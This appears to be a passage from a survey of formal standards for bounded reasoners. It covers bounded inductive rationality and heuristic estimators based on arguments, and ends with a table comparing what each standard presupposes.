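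Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose a standard for an agent in this position. In each round the agent chooses one of several options, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for it. A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two conditions:

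- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must keep testing it by taking the option it recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum of (reward − promise) over these tests, and it must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

Suppose a hypothesis always predicts a reward of 0.8 and the option it recommends always yields 0.5. Each test lowers the hypothesis's record by 0.3, so the agent may keep rejecting it. If the option yields 0.9 instead, each test raises the record, and the agent may reject the hypothesis only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's own estimate must then be at least 0.8. Since the agent's estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, it must also earn at least 0.8 a round in the long run, from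 this option or another.

The proof that such agents exist uses an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or less if it doesn't have enough money. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but a small allowance, such as 1/(n·i²) in round n for the ith hypothesis, lets each of them eventually bid again. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, while the average amount of allowance money given out per round tends to zero.

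An auction is much easier to run than a search for prices that defeat a trading firm. If the hypotheses may take on the order of t² steps in round t, the agent needs only slightly more, for example t² · log log t. Order t² is not enough for the agent if it faces real choices and expects less than the maximum reward infinitely often. So an agent must have more computing time than its hypotheses, just as a market must have more than its traders, but the agent's margin can be tiny.

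The standard also handles a decision version of the liar sentence. Option A pays 50 cents. Option B pays a dollar if the agent's program chooses A, and nothing if it chooses B. An agent that could work out its own choice in advance would always prefer the other option. The agent has to choose A or B, so it can't settle on a middle value the way a market can by pricing the liar sentence close to 50 cents.

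Many theories of learning judge an agent by its regret, the difference between its earnings and those of the best alternative policy. No agent without a source of randomness can make its regret small here. If it chooses A in a proportion q of rounds, it earns q/2 dollars a round. Always taking A would have earned 1/2, and always taking B would seem to have earned q, because B would have paid a dollar whenever the agent took A. For any q, the agent earns at least 25 cents a round less than one of these policies. Oesterheld and colleagues leave such hypothetical earnings out of their standard. A hypothesis that recommends A and predicts a payment of 50 cents is always correct, so the agent learns to take A in almost every round.

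Logical induction partly inspired their standard, but they argue that an agent can't simply use a logical inductor's probabilities to choose the option with the highest expected reward, because the inductor would have to estimate what would happen if the agent did something it won't do. Choosing at random now and then would provide evidence about every option, but they don't think rationality should require it. They conjecture that one could use logical inductors combined with randomness to construct agents that meet their standard.

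Resistance to exploitation is a theorem here. If the agent's hypotheses can identify an option that pays at least some known amount, the agent earns at least that amount on average in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues interpret this as immunity to schemes for extracting money. The agent can still lose a great deal before then, and they say that no theory could tell a reasoner how best to use, for example, ten hours of computing on whatever problem it is given.

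A standard that judges choices also constrains beliefs much less. The agent estimates only the reward of the option it takes, and it is an open question whether one could strengthen the standard to make the agent's beliefs as coherent as a logical inductor's. The standard also allows a wide range of choices. When two such agents play a game against each other repeatedly, they can settle close to any mix of outcomes that gives each more than it could guarantee alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, these outcomes include mutual cooperation.

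The set of hypotheses is an explicit parameter, like the distinguishers in outcome indistinguishability, and could be all programs of up to eight megabytes. Suppose that in round t the agent can take 60 cents or a bet that pays a dollar if the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of pi is 1, and nothing if it is 0. If nobody can predict these digits in polynomial time, an agent with polynomial-time hypotheses should take the 60 cents. An exponential-time hypothesis can compute the digit and recommend the bet when it is 1 and the 60 cents otherwise. If half the digits are 1, this earns 80 cents a round on average, and an agent that considers such hypotheses must do as well.

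### Estimates based on arguments

The standards so far reward a good record over many questions. Mathematicians also form opinions about single questions, often from arguments that fall short of proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts with twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. About one in ln N of the numbers up to N is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold for about one x in (ln N)². Around 10,000 this is roughly one in a hundred, so there should be about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100.

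The same argument wrongly predicts as many pairs of primes that differ by 1 as pairs that differ by 2, although one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. For twin primes, known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. Presuming independence gives a reasonable first guess, which a later argument may adjust or overturn.

A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess based on those arguments. It generalizes a proof checker, which returns a verdict only when an argument is a complete proof. Christiano and colleagues list six properties it should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should be the sum of its estimates, it should respect proofs, and repeating an argument should not change the estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six, so their main result is an open problem. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*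 (2024), Eric Neyman's thesis, continues the search for a single framework that covers a very large class of arguments.

Christiano and colleagues describe logical induction as a theory of learning from experience. A logical inductor wouldn't raise its price for the twin prime conjecture just because someone pointed out the argument above. It would come to rely on such arguments only after they had led to good predictions. Christiano and colleagues want to know what a reasoner has learned once it relies on these arguments. They think theories like logical induction may help to judge a proposed estimator but can't replace one.

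An estimator that depends on arguments can be manipulated by someone who chooses which arguments it sees. This person only has to mislead the estimator, whereas a trader has to make money from its mistakes. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimator's guess for A + B + C is 0. In fact A is +1 and the other two are −1, so the sum is −1. A proof that A is +1 moves the estimate to 1, further from the truth. Christiano and colleagues accept that even an ideal estimator would have this weakness, and that someone looking for misleading arguments will usually find some.

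Under a later standard, an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no information, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and after all twenty proofs the estimate equals the true sum, 78. Before seeing any proof, the estimator should expect its later estimates to average 90. If it expected a lower average, it should lower its estimate at once.

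An estimator could pass this test by treating questions about its own estimates as a special case. Christiano and colleagues therefore also consider a test against the facts. Given a distribution of quantities Y and a chosen predictor X, an estimator f is X-accurate if

E[(Y − f(Y)) · X] = 0.

If X is always 1, this means the average error is zero. Other choices of X test whether the errors follow a pattern given by X. Kosoy uses a condition of almost the same form for one variant of optimal estimators, where X may be the output of any polynomial-time program and the average only has to be close to zero.

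The later work on arguments also needs a class, in this case a set of predictors. Even a small set can make the standard too hard to meet. Christiano and colleagues show that when estimating the average product of several normally distributed quantities, finding an accurate linear estimator, the simplest kind, is at least as hard as counting the solutions to an NP problem.

### What each standard takes as given

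| Standard | What someone must choose first | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | Traders | A trader makes unlimited gains at limited risk |
| Incomplete models | A list of partial models, each with its gamblers | The forecasts don't converge to a model that holds |
| Optimal estimators | Rival programs and a distribution of questions | A rival has a noticeably lower average error |
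| Bounded inductive rationality | Hypotheses | The agent earns less than it expects, or keeps rejecting a hypothesis without a bad enough record |
| Heuristic estimators | Arguments and, for accuracy, predictors and a distribution | The estimate ignores an argument or has a predictable error |

Some of these choices are easier to justify than others. A reasoner's own resources can determine its rival estimators, since it is fair to ask whether another program could have done better in the same time. Resources also nearly determine the hypotheses of a boundedly rational agent, which needs only slightly more time than its hypotheses do. They don't determine a list of partial models, which has to come from some view of which patterns are likely or important. A heuristic estimator depends on the arguments supplied to it, so its estimate may be reasonable given those arguments and still reflect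 a biased selection.

The best-justified class has its own drawbacks. Optimal estimators require a distribution of questions, and they don't exist for some questions. Oesterheld and colleagues' agents exist for every sequence of decisions, but they can meet the standard without assigning any probabilities to mathematical statements. Neither theory replaces logical induction for someone who wants a program that gives every sentence a probability and works with any deductive process.
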